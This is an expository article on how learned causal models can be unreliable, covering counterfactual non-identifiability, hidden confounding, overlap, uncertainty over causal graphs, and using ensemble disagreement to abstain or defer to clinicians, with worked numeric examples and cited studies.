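# Knowing when a learned causal model is unreliable: uncertainty in counterfactual predictions, and when to defer to a human

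## Causal models, counterfactuals and the ways they go wrong

A causal model describes how some variables affect others, in enough detail to predict what would happen if someone changed one of them. A learned causal model gets at least part of that description from data. People use these models to predict whether a drug will help a particular patient, or whether a training course will help a particular person find work. These predictions are about actions nobody took, so there is usually no recorded outcome to check them against.

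In *From Observational Data to Clinical Recommendations*, Gutman, Sheiba and colleagues (2025) used hospital records to build a treatment recommender for patients admitted with acute heart failure who then developed kidney injury. Doctors treating these patients must either lower the dose of diuretics (drugs that drain fluid), which favours the kidneys, or hold or raise it, which favours the heart, and no clear guideline settles the choice. The team used data from 2,157 hospital stays, with about 200 recorded features each, to model how far kidney function would recover under either choice. Under the doctors' actual decisions, kidney function recovered on average 22% of the way back to its level at admission. The team estimated that following the best model's recommendations would have raised this to 46%, and that lowering the dose for everyone would have raised it to 38%. The difference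 between these two estimates was not statistically significant.

The 22% was measured, but the 46% is an estimate, because wherever the doctor chose differently from the model, it depends on an outcome that never happened.

### What a causal model contains

A structural causal model consists of equations stating how each variable is determined by its direct causes and unobserved noise, together with the probabilities of the noise. *On Pearl's Hierarchy and the Foundations of Causal Inference* (Bareinboim, Correa and colleagues, 2020) writes each equation as v = f(pa, u), where pa stands for the direct causes and u for the noise. The causal graph has an arrow from each variable to those it directly affects, so it shows which variables enter each equation but not the equation's form. Often several graphs fit the same data equally well, so even the arrows can be in doubt. An action that sets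 treatment T to the value t, written do(T = t), replaces the equation for T with the constant t and leaves every other equation unchanged.

A second vocabulary starts from the outcomes. Each person has two potential outcomes, Y¹ with the treatment and Y⁰ without it, whichever of the two comes about. From these follow three effects:

- the individual effect, Y¹ − Y⁰ for one person;
- the conditional effect, τ(x) = E[Y¹ − Y⁰ | X = x], the average over people with the same recorded features x;
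- the average effect, E[Y¹ − Y⁰], over everyone.

Bareinboim and colleagues use a hypothetical drug to show how much an average effect can differ from the effects on different groups of patients. A quarter of patients are naturally resistant to the disease. All of them survive with the drug, and 70% survive without it. The other patients all die with the drug, and 30% survive without it. The drug therefore raises survival by 30 percentage points among resistant patients and lowers it by 30 points among the rest, so its average effect is 0.25 × 30 − 0.75 × 30 = −15 points.

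### Seeing, doing and imagining

Doctors in this example cannot observe resistance directly, but they see a symptom that only resistant patients show, and they mostly prescribe the drug when they see it. As a result, three questions each have a different answer.

In the records, 74% of patients who took the drug survived, compared with 32% of those who did not. Yet giving the drug to everyone would leave 25% alive, while giving it to no one would leave 40% alive. The drug appears to save lives in the records because doctors gave it mainly to people it helps. The causal model's equations also let us calculate the chance that a particular patient who died without the drug would have survived with it, which is about 2%.

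The computer scientist Judea Pearl arranged these questions in a hierarchy of seeing, doing and imagining. Strictly, only the last is about a counterfactual, meaning the outcome a particular unit would have had under an action it did not receive. *A Distributional Perspective on Pearl's Causal Hierarchy* (2026) notes that questions about actions typically concern the future, while counterfactual questions concern events that have already occurred. A doctor choosing a treatment for the next patient can manage with answers about actions, but a review board asking whether a death was avoidable needs a counterfactual answer.

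Working out what would have happened under a different treatment is harder because the actual outcome is evidence about the person. *From Statistical to Causal Learning* (2022) gives the example of a treatment A whose failure may reveal a rare condition for which treatment B would have worked. The calculation therefore has to update the probabilities of the noise using the observed outcome before it replaces the treatment equation and recomputes the outcome with the updated noise. This update requires the equations themselves, which generally can't be learned from experiments.

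For example, let the treatment T and the noise U be two separate fair coin flips. In model A, the outcome Y equals U. In model B, Y is 1 if T and U differ and 0 otherwise.

| U | Model A: Y⁰ | Model A: Y¹ | Model B: Y⁰ | Model B: Y¹ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

In both models, Y = 1 half the time whichever value T is set to, and each combination of T and Y makes up a quarter of the observational data. But for a treated person with Y = 1, A implies that U was 1 and the outcome would also have been 1 without treatment, while B implies that U was 0 and the outcome would have been 0. The treatment has no effect on anyone in A and reverses everyone's outcome in B, so its average effect is zero in both. *Counterfactual Credit Assignment in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (2020) presents the same pair as two versions of a betting game on a coin toss. In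 one, you win if your guess matches the toss, and in the other, you win on heads whatever you guess.

A larger trial would not help. *The Causal Description Gap* (Emadi, 2026) proves that no number of experiments that fix variables to chosen values can distinguish the two models, and that a system made of m such pairs leaves 2^m sets of counterfactual answers possible. This problem is common, since Bareinboim and colleagues proved that for almost every structural causal model there is another that agrees with it on all such experiments but disagrees on some counterfactual.

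One response is to give up on counterfactual questions. *Causal Structure Learning* (2017) repeats the statistician Philip Dawid's objection that statements about the joint behaviour of the noise under different actions are untestable in principle, because nobody can observe the same unit under more than one action. He is plainly right about the two coins. Some systems partly avoid the problem by letting an experimenter feed different versions of an input to different mechanisms in the same unit, and Park and Lee (2026) study the counterfactual actions this makes available in *Generalizing Causal Decision-Making*. More often, people assume additional structure. *Counterfactual World Models* (2026) describes the simplest kind, additive noise. If Y = g(T) + U, a treated person's U is Y − g(1), and the same U can be used to predict their outcome under the other action. Suppose a treated patient's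 creatinine, a blood marker of kidney function, ends at 1.4, where the model predicted 1.6 with treatment and 1.9 without. Then U is −0.2, and the counterfactual without treatment is 1.9 − 0.2 = 1.7. For the two coins, assuming additivity selects model A, because a zero average effect then means a zero effect for everybody. No experiment on T could show that choice to be wrong, so support for it must come from elsewhere, such as the physics of the system.

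### What identifies a conditional effect

Effects on groups are a more modest target. A quantity is identified if unlimited data of the given kind, together with the stated assumptions, would fix it to a single value. Under suitable assumptions the conditional effect is identified from ordinary records as

τ(x) = E[Y | T = 1, x] − E[Y | T = 0, x],

a comparison of treated and untreated people with the same features. In the drug example it is enough to compare patients who share the symptom status. Among those with the symptom, survival is 100% with the drug and 70% without. Among those lacking it, the figures are about 2% and 31%. Weighting by the size of the two groups (24% and 76%) returns the correct 25% and 40%. The formula depends on these conditions:

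- No interference between units: one person's treatment does not change another's outcome. If this fails, as it can with contagious disease, a patient has no single "untreated outcome", because it varies with who else got treated.
- Overlap: every kind of patient had a real chance of receiving each action, 0 < P(T = 1 | x) < 1. If this fails, the model's figure for the missing action is extrapolation.
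- No hidden confounding: no unrecorded factor influenced both the treatment and the outcome. If this fails, the estimate settles on a wrong number, however many records there are.

Another, smaller condition is that each treatment comes in only one version. Gutman and colleagues acknowledge that they violate it, because their "increase" option combines patients whose dose went up with patients whose dose stayed the same.

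Analysts can examine overlap by estimating the propensity, the probability that a patient with given features received the treatment. In the heart-failure data, 69 of the 530 test stays fell outside the range where both choices were reasonably common. Hidden confounding is worse, because no test on the data can rule it out. The usual remedy is to ask the doctors what they look at. Recording what they use can remove the confounding but reveal a lack of overlap. Park and Lee describe a clinic that gives treatment 0 to the oldest fifth of patients and treatment 1 to everyone else. With one choice of their numbers, nobody on treatment 0 recovers and 37.5% of those on treatment 1 do, although 40% of all patients would recover if given treatment 0 and only 30% if given treatment 1. Adding age to the records removes the hidden confounding but leaves no overlap, since no age group received both treatments.

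### Kinds of doubt, and kinds of change

Suppose the hospital in the drug example never recorded the symptom. An analyst with 1,000 patients would estimate the drug's effect on survival at +42 points, with a 95% margin of error of about 6 points. With 100,000 patients, the margin would fall to 0.6, even though the true effect is −15. The margin measures only sampling uncertainty, which more data of the same kind would remove. Uncertainty about whether the effect is +42 or −15 is identification uncertainty, which more of that data can't reduce. Resolving it requires different evidence, such as a record of the symptom or a randomized trial. Without such evidence, the analyst can assume a limit on the hidden factor's strength and calculate a range for the effect instead of a single number.

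Outcome noise is a separate problem. Non-resistant patients who go without the drug survive 30% of the time, and even a perfect model of the recorded variables could only predict a 30% chance of survival for each of them. Machine-learning papers tend to call this aleatoric uncertainty and use "epistemic" for doubt about the fitted model. Epistemic uncertainty in that sense can be small even when the answer is badly wrong. Jesson, Mindermann and colleagues (2021) illustrate this in *Quantifying Ignorance in Individual-Level Causal-Effect Estimates under Hidden Confounding* with a set of fitted models that agree closely wherever data is plentiful but are all biased in the same direction.

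A causal model can also become unreliable when it is moved to a new setting. Under covariate shift, the mix of cases changes, as when the new hospital has older patients, but the way outcomes arise stays the same. Memmesheimer, Heuveline and Hesser (2025), in *A Systematic Review of Conformal Inference Procedures for Treatment Effect Estimation*, write this as a change in P(X) with P(Y | X) fixed. Under mechanism shift, the equation for some variable changes. For example, the new hospital might monitor kidney patients more closely, so that the same patient on the same dose does better there. Covariate shift is visible in the features as soon as new patients arrive, but a change in how outcomes arise may be visible only once the outcomes are known.

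Covariate shift and mechanism shift can both occur within a single hospital. Memmesheimer and colleagues point out that estimating effects can involve covariate shift from the start, because a model of outcomes under treatment learns from treated patients and is then applied to untreated patients, who often differ from them. Gutman and colleagues warn that a recommender can itself cause mechanism shift if its presence changes how doctors treat patients.

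### Why held-out accuracy is a poor check

The standard test of a predictive model is its accuracy on cases kept out of training. Those cases contain only the outcomes of actions people took.

In the mid-1990s the computer scientist Rich Caruana worked on models to help decide which pneumonia patients to admit to hospital. According to *Target specification bias, counterfactual prediction, and algorithmic fairness in healthcare* (2023), one learning algorithm produced the rule that asthma lowers a patient's risk of dying. The rule described the records correctly, because doctors gave asthmatic patients more care and more of them lived. But an admission decision depends on what would happen if the hospital sent the patient home, as *Why Do Probabilistic Clinical Models Fail To Transport Between Sites?* (2023) puts it. Testing on a held-out set would have confirmed the rule, because the asthmatic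 patients in it had received the same extra care.

The heart-failure study has a quieter instance. Two of its models, ridge regression and a tree-based method called BART, predicted held-out outcomes about equally well. Ridge explained 62% of the variance among patients whose dose went down and 53% among the others; BART explained 58% and 59%. Yet the estimated recovery from following ridge's recommendations was 46%, and from following BART's it was 20%, slightly below what the doctors achieved. An effect is a difference between two predictions, and errors too small to matter in either can swamp it. (The 46% and the 20% are themselves estimates that assume no hidden confounding.)

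Randomized trials provide a better check than ordinary records. Because chance assigns the treatment, the outcomes in each arm show what happens under that treatment, and *From algorithms to action* (2022) notes that the usual validation methods then apply. On ordinary records, those methods are valid only if there is no hidden confounding. Even a trial shows only one potential outcome per person, so it cannot check an individual effect, as the example of the two coins showed. Many researchers use simulation instead. Gutman and colleagues kept their real patients but simulated both potential outcomes for each one, and their estimates of how well each policy would do were mostly close to the simulated true values. Such a test is useful for finding bugs and judging sample size, but it gives little reassurance about hidden confounding, because they built the simulated effects from recorded features.

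### Responses to a doubtful model

When a prediction is doubtful, its user can act on it anyway, abstain (give no answer), gather more data, or defer (pass the case to a human or a trusted default policy). The sensible choice depends on the kind of doubt. Outcome noise alone is no reason to avoid acting on the prediction, since nobody could do better from the same features. Sampling uncertainty is a reason to collect more cases like the one at hand. More records of the same kind do not help with identification uncertainty, and Jesson and colleagues suggest recording additional confounders instead.

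Gutman and colleagues deferred to the doctor on the 69 stays without overlap, and on a further 139 where even mild hidden confounding left it unclear which dose was better. For all of these, they assumed the doctor would make the same choice as in the records. Deferring makes some sense when hidden confounding is the concern, because the unrecorded factor is often something the doctor saw at the bedside and can still see in the next patient.

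## Uncertainty about the causal graph

The calculations so far used a known causal graph. Often an analyst has only a table of records from which to learn the graph, and the records usually fit several graphs that imply different effects for the same action.

### Why several graphs survive

In the causal chain A→B→C, variable A affects C through B. In the reverse chain C→B→A, C affects A through B, and in the fork A←B→C, B affects both A and C. Changing A changes C only in the first graph, but all three imply the same pattern in the recorded data: A and C are correlated, and the correlation disappears among cases with the same value of B. If B is instead a collider (A→B←C), A and C are independent overall but correlated among cases with the same value of B.

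Suppose the relationships are linear, the noise is Gaussian and every variable has variance 1. The correlation is 0.8 between A and B, 0.8 between B and C, and 0.64 between A and C. Raising A by one unit then raises C by 0.64 under the chain A → B → C, but doesn't change C under the chain C → B → A or the fork A ← B → C. Extra records would make the estimate of the 0.64 correlation more precise, but they wouldn't favour any of the three graphs.

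Graphs that imply the same independences form an equivalence class. They share the same links, ignoring direction, and the same colliders in which the two parents are not linked. Sampling uncertainty is doubt about which class is right, and identification uncertainty is doubt about which graph within that class is right.

A standard method, the PC algorithm, finds the class by testing for independence. It starts with a link between every pair of variables and deletes a link if the two variables look independent given some set S of the others. For Gaussian data it computes the correlation r that remains after adjusting for S, and treats the variables as dependent if

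|½ ln((1 + r)/(1 − r))| × √(n − |S| − 3)

exceeds a cutoff, which is 1.96 for a test at the 5% level. Here n is the number of records and |S| the number of variables in S. The algorithm then marks the colliders, and directs any other link whose reversal would create a new collider or a loop. Other algorithms score whole graphs by how well they fit, subtract a penalty for each arrow, and search for the best score.

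The PC algorithm assumes faithfulness, which means that independences in the data come from missing arrows in the causal graph and never from effects that happen to cancel.

### Listing the effect under every graph

Maathuis, Kalisch and Bühlmann (2009), in *Estimating high-dimensional intervention effects from observational data*, compute the effect of X on Y under every graph in the estimated class. They use the records and a cutoff for the tests, and assume Gaussian variables, faithfulness and no unrecorded common causes. For each graph, they regress Y on X and the direct causes of X in that graph. The effect is the coefficient of X, or zero if Y is a direct cause of X.

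In the chain A→B→C, A has no causes to adjust for, so the estimated effect of A on C is 0.64. In the other two graphs, B is a cause of A, and adjusting for B brings the coefficient to 0. The output is the list {0.64, 0, 0}. The smallest absolute value is a lower bound on the size of the effect. Here that bound is 0, so the data can't rule out that A has no effect on C.

Listing every graph soon becomes too slow. With 9 candidate causes it took about 18 seconds on average, and with 14 at least one run in ten took more than 48 hours. A local version looks only at the possible sets of direct causes of X, and took 2.8 seconds with 99 candidates. It finds the same distinct values but does not count how many graphs give each one, so its list for A and C is {0.64, 0}. *Polynomial-Time Algorithms for Counting and Sampling Markov Equivalent DAGs with Applications* (2022) gives an example in which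 one effect holds in 6 of 10 graphs, a proportion the local version would not reveal. (A DAG, or directed acyclic graph, is one whose arrows form no loops.) The paper's algorithms make the counting fast, but 6 in 10 is a probability only if all ten graphs were equally plausible to begin with.

Maathuis and colleagues applied the local version to 71 samples of a bacterium, with measurements of 4,088 genes, to find genes that affect its production of vitamin B2. The share of genes with a single possible effect rose from 77.5% to 98.1% when the significance level of the tests was changed from 1% to 50%. A short list of possible effects is therefore weak evidence of certainty, because it reflects the ambiguity within the estimated class but not the chance that the class is wrong. In one of their simulations, the true class allowed only one effect, of about 0.63, but the method also reported zero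 because it estimated the wrong class in some of the 50 data sets.

### Averaging over graphs

Bayesian structure learning handles both kinds of doubt by giving every graph a probability. The analyst chooses a prior p(G) for each graph G, and Bayes' theorem gives

p(G | D) ∝ p(G) p(D | G),

where p(D | G) is the probability of the data under the graph, averaged over the possible strengths of its arrows. A prediction is then the average of the graphs' predictions, weighted by these probabilities.

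If the analyst gives the three graphs on A, B and C equal priors and treats their parameters alike, the probability of each graph stays near one third no matter how many records are collected. The average effect of A on C is then 0.64/3, or about 0.21, which is wrong under all three graphs. The full distribution is more useful. It gives a one-third chance that the effect is 0.64 and a two-thirds chance that it is zero, though these odds come entirely from the prior.

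Three variables allow 25 graphs, and 12 allow more than 10²⁶. *DiBS* (Lorch, Schölkopf and colleagues, 2021) puts the limit for exact calculation at about 20 variables. Its method searches over continuous quantities instead of graphs. It gives each variable i two vectors, uᵢ for its role as a cause and vᵢ for its role as an effect. The probability of an arrow from i to j is 1/(1 + exp(−α uᵢ·vⱼ)), where α controls how sharply the probability moves towards 0 or 1. The prior penalises vectors that are likely to produce loops. The algorithm adjusts a set of candidate solutions, called particles, until together they approximate the posterior, as *Trust Your ∇* (2022) describes.

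DiBS takes the records, the priors and a form for the equations, which may be neural networks. It returns a sample of graphs with fitted equations, so the user can compute the effect under each graph. Storage grows only with the number of variables times the length of the vectors, but the answer is approximate, and a limited set of particles can miss a plausible graph.

### Intervals that allow for the choice of graph

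A common shortcut is to learn one graph and then compute an ordinary confidence interval as if the graph had been known in advance. Gradu, Zrnic and colleagues (2022) tested this in *Valid Inference After Causal Discovery* on 10 unrelated variables. In such data, a search will sometimes find two variables that correlate by chance and draw an arrow between them. The same chance correlation then tends to make the interval for that arrow exclude zero. Nominal 95% intervals missed the true effect more than 5% of the time, even with 10,000 records.

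One remedy is to choose the graph on part of the data and estimate the effect on the rest. Another is to divide the permitted error by the number of candidate graphs, which gives 0.05/25 = 0.002 for three variables and is hopeless for twelve. Gradu and colleagues instead add random noise to each graph's score before picking the winner, so that the choice depends less on accidents of the sample. The inputs are the records, a set of candidate graphs, a score that no single record can change by more than τ, and a setting ε. The noise comes from a Laplace distribution of scale 2τ/ε. The analyst then computes ordinary intervals at a stricter error level,

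α̃ = (α − γ) exp(−nε²/2 − ε√(n ln(2/γ)/2)),

where α is the error level wanted and γ is any number between 0 and α. With 500 records, ε = 0.025, α = 0.05 and γ = 0.01, α̃ is about 0.014. The analyst computes a 98.6% interval, about a quarter wider than the usual one, and can rely on it as a 95% interval. Splitting the data to get intervals of the same width would leave only 37% of the records for choosing the graph. The extra computation is small once the graphs have scores, and a greedy version avoids scoring them all.

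The guarantee covers only the effect calculated from the chosen graph. If the search picks C→B→A when A→B→C is true, a valid interval for the effect of A on C will lie around 0, even though the true effect is 0.64.

Strieder and Drton (2023), in *Confidence in Causal Inference under Structure Uncertainty in Linear Causal Models*, aim to infer the true causal effect. They assume linear relationships and Gaussian noise with the same variance in every equation, which together identify a single graph. For example, suppose A causes B through B = A + noise, where A and the noise each have variance 1, so B has variance 2. If B caused A instead, the noise variances would have to be 2 for B and 0.5 for A, which the equal-variance assumption rules out.

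Given the data and an error level, the procedure tests each possible effect size to see whether any graph with that effect fits adequately. The sizes that pass form the confidence region. If a graph with the influence running the other way is still plausible, the region can be an interval plus a separate point at zero. The procedure needs to check only orderings of the variables and discards most of them early, but the amount of computation still grows faster than exponentially, and the largest experiments had 12 variables.

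In simulations with 6 variables, they compared this method with the bootstrap, which resamples the data and learns a new graph each time. Nominal 95% bootstrap intervals covered the true effect as little as 70% of the time when effects were weak, while their intervals covered it at least 98% of the time. *Dual Likelihood for Causal Inference under Structure Uncertainty* (2024) traces the bootstrap's failure to singular points where different models meet. Near such a point, a small change in the data can change which graph is learned and make the estimate jump.

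Strieder and Drton also used 853 measurements of 10 proteins in human immune cells. Their intervals covered 84 of the 90 effects calculated from the accepted graph, compared with 66 and 72 for two kinds of bootstrap interval. But 67 of the 90 intervals contained both zero and non-zero effects, so even with a strong assumption, the data were usually not enough to tell whether one protein affects another at all.

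### Where all of these methods break

Faithfulness excludes effects that cancel exactly, but near-cancellation does almost as much damage. Robins, Scheines and colleagues (2003), in *Uniform consistency in causal inference*, give an example with smoking X, disease Y and an unrecorded common cause Z, all scaled to variance 1:

X = aZ + noise, Y = bX + cZ + noise.

The correlation between X and Y is b + ac. With b = 0.72, a = 0.9 and c = −0.8, it is exactly zero, although smoking has a large effect. If c is −0.79 instead, faithfulness holds again, but the correlation is only 0.009, and an analyst with data on 10,000 people would usually miss it and conclude that smoking is harmless.

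A larger study would catch this case, but it would miss others with a different choice of c. Robins and colleagues prove that for every sample size there are two distributions that have different causal effects but produce data too similar to tell them apart. For any fixed true distribution, the usual algorithms reach the right answer given enough records, but nobody can say in advance how many are enough. Nor can any confidence interval both keep its promised coverage and eventually exclude every false value. These limits hold even without hidden common causes if the time order of the variables is unknown, and they apply to averaging over graphs as well as to choosing one.

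The theorem does not apply under some stronger assumptions, such as equal noise variances. *Strong Faithfulness and Uniform Consistency in Causal Inference* (Zhang and Spirtes, 2003) strengthens faithfulness itself and shows that the typical algorithms, some with modifications, then have error guarantees that do not depend on the unknown truth. *A Uniformly Consistent Estimator of Causal Effects under the k-Triangle-Faithfulness Assumption* (Spirtes and Zhang, 2014) does the same with a condition that, roughly, prevents cancellation from hiding more than a fixed fraction of an arrow's strength. Data can't confirm such a condition because a nearly cancelled effect looks like no effect, so the condition has to come from knowledge of the subject.

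Unrecorded common causes can also make the methods confidently wrong. Suppose one hidden factor influences X₁ and Y, another influences X₂ and Y, and neither X₁ nor X₂ affects Y. Then X₁ and X₂ are independent and each correlates with Y, which is exactly the pattern of X₁→Y←X₂. Maathuis and colleagues point out that their method would report two real effects here, even with unlimited data. (Bounding an effect when the graph is known but a confounder is missing is a separate problem, which a later section takes up.)

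The true graph may be missing from the set under consideration because there is a hidden cause, or because the system has feedback and all of these methods exclude loops. Posterior probabilities add up to one over the graphs considered, whether or not any of them is right, so a probability of 99% means only that a graph is much more probable than the others in the set.

### Tests that can refute a graph

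An analyst can check a proposed graph by testing the independences it implies. For example, A→B→C implies that A and C are independent given B. If A and C still have a correlation of 0.1 after controlling for B in 1,000 records, the test used in the PC algorithm gives a statistic of about 3.2. This is well above the 5% significance cutoff of 1.96, so the graph fails the check.

One way to test a causal graph is to check whether the data show the independences it implies. If the chain A → B → C fails this test, the reversed chain A ← B ← C and the fork A ← B → C fail too, because all three imply that A and C are independent given B. A pass therefore supports all three equally. A graph with an arrow between every pair of variables implies no independences, so this test can never reject it. A large, sparse graph implies many, and at the 5% level about one in twenty true independences will fail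 by chance. With few records, badly wrong graphs can pass.

The PC algorithm sometimes finds two colliders that require opposite directions for the same link, which is a warning that the learned graph may be unreliable. In a small sample, the conflict may be due to chance. Maathuis and colleagues suggest treating it as a sign of hidden variables when there are many records for each variable.

### Benchmarks, and graphs from language models

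Developers usually test discovery algorithms on simulated data, where they know the true graph. Reisach, Seiler and Weichwald (2021), in *Beware of the Simulated DAG!*, found that the variables' variances in the usual simulations can reveal the causal order. Each variable inherits variance from its causes and has its own added noise, so variance tends to grow along the arrows. A typical simulator draws arrow strengths with absolute values between 0.5 and 2. Two thirds of these values exceed 1, which is enough by itself to make the effect more variable than the cause.

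"Beware of the Simulated DAG!" (Reisach et al., 2021) defines varsortability as the share of directed paths that lead from a variable with lower variance to one with higher variance, counting ties as half. Varsortability averaged above 0.94 in the paper's simulated linear graphs. A simple baseline that sorts the variables by variance, then regresses each on the ones before it, matched leading algorithms such as NOTEARS. After every variable was rescaled to variance 1, those algorithms recovered neither the true graph nor its equivalence class.

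In real data, the variance of a length depends on whether it was recorded in metres or yards, so accuracy on these benchmarks is a poor guide to error rates elsewhere. Rescaling the benchmark data doesn't fully fix the problem, because the simulations also leave a telltale pattern in the correlations. Strieder and Drton's equal-variance assumption is also sensitive to units, and for the protein data they restricted the analysis to proteins measured on similar scales.

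Real data sets with an accepted graph avoid this problem, but the accepted graph may itself contain some errors. Gradu and colleagues give this caution about the protein data, where some apparent errors may come from the accepted graph.

Researchers have also begun to ask language models which variables cause which. *From Guess2Graph* (2025) examines when unreliable experts can safely improve discovery from limited data. For A, B and C, text about the subject may show which way the arrows run, which no number of records can. But this also means the records can't be used to correct the language model's answer. If it picks the wrong member of an equivalence class 20% of the time, an analyst who adopts its choices will be wrong just as often, even when the class is right and the data are unlimited.

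A well-known benchmark graph may give a misleading estimate of that error rate because it may be in the model's training text, as the protein graph, published in 2005, could easily be. A better test would use arrows that experiments established after the model's training ended. Until someone has measured the error rate on comparable problems, it is safer to treat the model's graph as one prior among several and check whether the recommended action changes under the others.

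## Cases unlike the training data

Even with the right causal graph and no hidden confounding, a model may have no useful data on a particular patient. The patient may be unlike anyone in the records, such as a 30-year-old at a hospital whose records cover only the elderly. Or the records may contain hundreds of similar patients who all went untreated, so there is no evidence of how such a patient responds to treatment. In either case, an ordinary neural network outputs a single estimate, with no sign that the data are missing.

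Jesson, Shalit and colleagues argue in *Identifying Causal-Effect Inference Failure with Uncertainty-Aware Models* (2020) that missing overlap is a kind of covariate shift, so one measure of uncertainty can detect both problems.

### Missing overlap as covariate shift

A typical effect model has one part, μ₁(x), that learns outcomes with treatment from treated patients, and another, μ₀(x), that learns outcomes without treatment from untreated ones. What matters for μ₁ is therefore how common a patient's features are among the treated, which Bayes' theorem gives as

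p(x | T = 1) = P(T = 1 | x) p(x) / P(T = 1).

Suppose a hospital has records of 10,000 patients and treated 4,000 of them, including only two of the 1,000 who were over 85. The over-85s make up 10% of the records but only 0.05% of the data for μ₁, so μ₁ has to extrapolate for them, much as it would for patients from a different hospital. The same problem affects μ₀ when the propensity is near 1, and it affects both models when a patient is unlike anyone in the records.

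Training a network to be uncertain about unfamiliar inputs is usually hard because nobody knows in advance what those inputs will look like. When overlap is missing, the analyst does know, because the unfamiliar inputs are the same patients with the treatment flipped. Jesson and colleagues used these flipped cases to train one of their models, penalising confident representations of them. In a small illustration, the model's uncertainty then rose more sharply where overlap ended, but in a larger experiment with images, the errors barely changed.

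### Measuring disagreement

The method needs many versions of the model that all fit the data about equally well. Training the same network several times from different random starting points produces such a set, called an ensemble. A Bayesian neural network instead has a probability distribution over its weights, and each complete set of weights drawn from it is one version. Jesson and colleagues approximate this with dropout, which takes less computation and switches off random parts of the network during training. They leave it on when making predictions, so each of 100 passes uses a slightly different network. The versions should agree where data is plentiful, because the data constrains them all, but they can differ elsewhere.

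The variance of the difference between a patient's two potential outcomes then splits into two terms:

Var[Y¹ − Y⁰ | x] = E[Var(Y¹ − Y⁰ | μ₁(x), μ₀(x))] + Var[μ₁(x) − μ₀(x)].

The first term is outcome noise, averaged over the versions of the model, and Jesson and colleagues leave it out. The second term is the disagreement between versions about that effect. To use it, an analyst would:

1. train M versions of the model, or one network with dropout;
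2. have each version j predict both outcomes for the new patient, and subtract to get τⱼ = μ₁ⱼ(x) − μ₀ⱼ(x);
3. compute the variance V(x), which is the mean of the τⱼ² minus the square of the mean of the τⱼ;
4. abstain if V(x) is above a cutoff.

Suppose four versions of a model predict what percentage of their lost kidney function two patients will recover. Patient A resembles many treated and many untreated patients in the records, while Patient B resembles only untreated ones.

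| Version | A: treated | A: untreated | A: effect | B: treated | B: untreated | B: effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 62 | 50 | 12 | 80 | 50 | 30 |
| 2 | 60 | 50 | 10 | 45 | 50 | −5 |
| 3 | 61 | 49 | 12 | 66 | 49 | 17 |
| 4 | 57 | 51 | 6 | 29 | 51 | −22 |

The average effect is 10 points for A and 5 for B. The variance V(x) is 6 for A (a standard deviation of about 2.4 points) and about 400 for B (a standard deviation of about 20 points). All of B's extra uncertainty comes from its treated outcome.

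Having each version do its own subtraction cancels any error common to its two predictions. If both predictions are 10 points too optimistic, the version's estimate of the effect is still right, but adding the variances of the two outcomes would count that error twice.

There is also a reason to use the variance in particular. *Epistemic Reject Option Prediction* (2025) proposes abstaining when the expected regret, meaning the loss that better knowledge of the truth would avoid, exceeds the loss assigned to abstaining. With squared error, reporting m when the true effect is τ adds an avoidable loss of (m − τ)². If the versions are a fair sample of what the truth might be and m is their mean, the expected regret is exactly V(x). If the loss assigned to abstaining is 100, the same as for a 10-point error, the system should answer for A and abstain for B. The weak point is the assumption that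 the versions are a fair sample.

### Comparison with propensity trimming

The older practice, propensity trimming, discards cases whose estimated propensity is close to 0 or 1, for example below 0.1 or above 0.9. Analysts developed it to estimate average effects, which they report only for the remaining cases. For individual recommendations, trimming means that some patients get no recommendation.

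A propensity is a proportion, so it doesn't depend on how many patients there are. Jesson and colleagues built a data set of handwritten digits to show why this matters. Each image represents a patient, and the digit determines the effect of treatment. Of about 12,000 training images, 6,000 are nines, and one in nine of these gets the treatment. Each other digit has about 667 images. All the twos get the treatment, and the remaining digits get it half the time.

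Trimming rightly discards the twos, since no untreated two exists. But it also starts to discard nines, whose propensity is only 0.11, before threes, whose propensity is 0.5, even though the nines give the most reliable estimate. There are about 667 treated and 5,333 untreated nines, compared with 333 treated and 333 untreated threes. If outcomes had equal noise variance σ² in every group, the variance of a simple comparison of means would be σ²(1/667 + 1/5,333) ≈ 0.0017σ² for nines and σ²(1/333 + 1/333) ≈ 0.0060σ² for threes.

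In one set of runs, the system abstained on half the images. On the rest, where true effects were either +1 or −1, the typical (root-mean-square) error was 0.29 when it abstained at random, 0.23 when it used a propensity rule and 0.03 when it used disagreement.

A second experiment tested models on people unlike those in the training data. It used data on 747 infants from a trial of specialist home visits, with simulated outcomes so that the true effects were known. Jesson and colleagues removed all children of unmarried mothers, about half the total, from the training set and hid marital status from the models. They then tested the models on children of both married and unmarried mothers. One model was a Bayesian T-learner, which trains separate networks on treated and untreated cases. When it abstained on half the cases, its error was 2.3 with random abstention, 2.3 with the propensity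 rule and 1.3 with disagreement. All six kinds of model they tried improved in the same way. The propensity rule did not help because an unfamiliar child can have an ordinary propensity.

These results may somewhat overstate how well disagreement works. The team set the cutoffs on the training data, so a rule that reacts to unfamiliar cases could have withheld predictions for more than half of the test cases. But disagreement also gave the lowest error on the original data, with no induced shift and only a tenth of predictions withheld. Its error was 0.7, compared with 0.9 for propensity and 1.0 for random abstention.

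Propensity is easier to check than disagreement between networks. The records show which treatment every patient received, so an analyst can test a propensity model on held-out patients, whereas disagreement depends on how the networks behave where there are no outcomes to check them against. Propensity also helps an analyst choose a remedy when V(x) is high. More records would help if the cause is that such patients are rare, but if the cause is that doctors never treat them, only a change of practice or a trial could supply the missing outcomes. The heart-failure recommender of Gutman and colleagues uses both propensity and disagreement.

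### Why models can agree and be wrong

Disagreement is a useful warning only if the versions differ on cases unlike the training data. *Predictive Uncertainty for Neural CAE Surrogates* (2026), on networks that stand in for engineering simulations, points out that ensemble members can settle on highly correlated solutions. Their predictions then differ little, even if they are all wrong. Members that share an architecture, training data and training method can easily make the same mistake.

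A Bayesian model's predictions for cases unlike its training data depend heavily on the prior. Izmailov, Nicholson and colleagues (2021) prove a simple version of this in *Dangers of Bayesian Model Averaging under Covariate Shift*. If an input is zero in every training case, the data provides no information about the weight attached to it, so with independent priors the posterior for that weight is the same as its prior.

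Suppose no patient in the training data was on dialysis, and the model for treated outcomes includes a term w × dialysis, where w has a prior variance of s². For the first dialysis patient, a Bayesian model adds s² to the variance of its prediction. The analyst chose this number when setting the prior, so it isn't a finding about dialysis. Ordinary training with a penalty on large weights instead pushes w towards zero. Every member of an ensemble trained this way would ignore dialysis, so dialysis would not increase the disagreement between their predictions.

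The Bayesian treatment can also make the predictions themselves less accurate. Izmailov and colleagues report that a Bayesian network classified 44% of heavily pixelated images correctly, compared with 69% for an ordinarily trained network, although the Bayesian network was more than 5 percentage points better on clean images.

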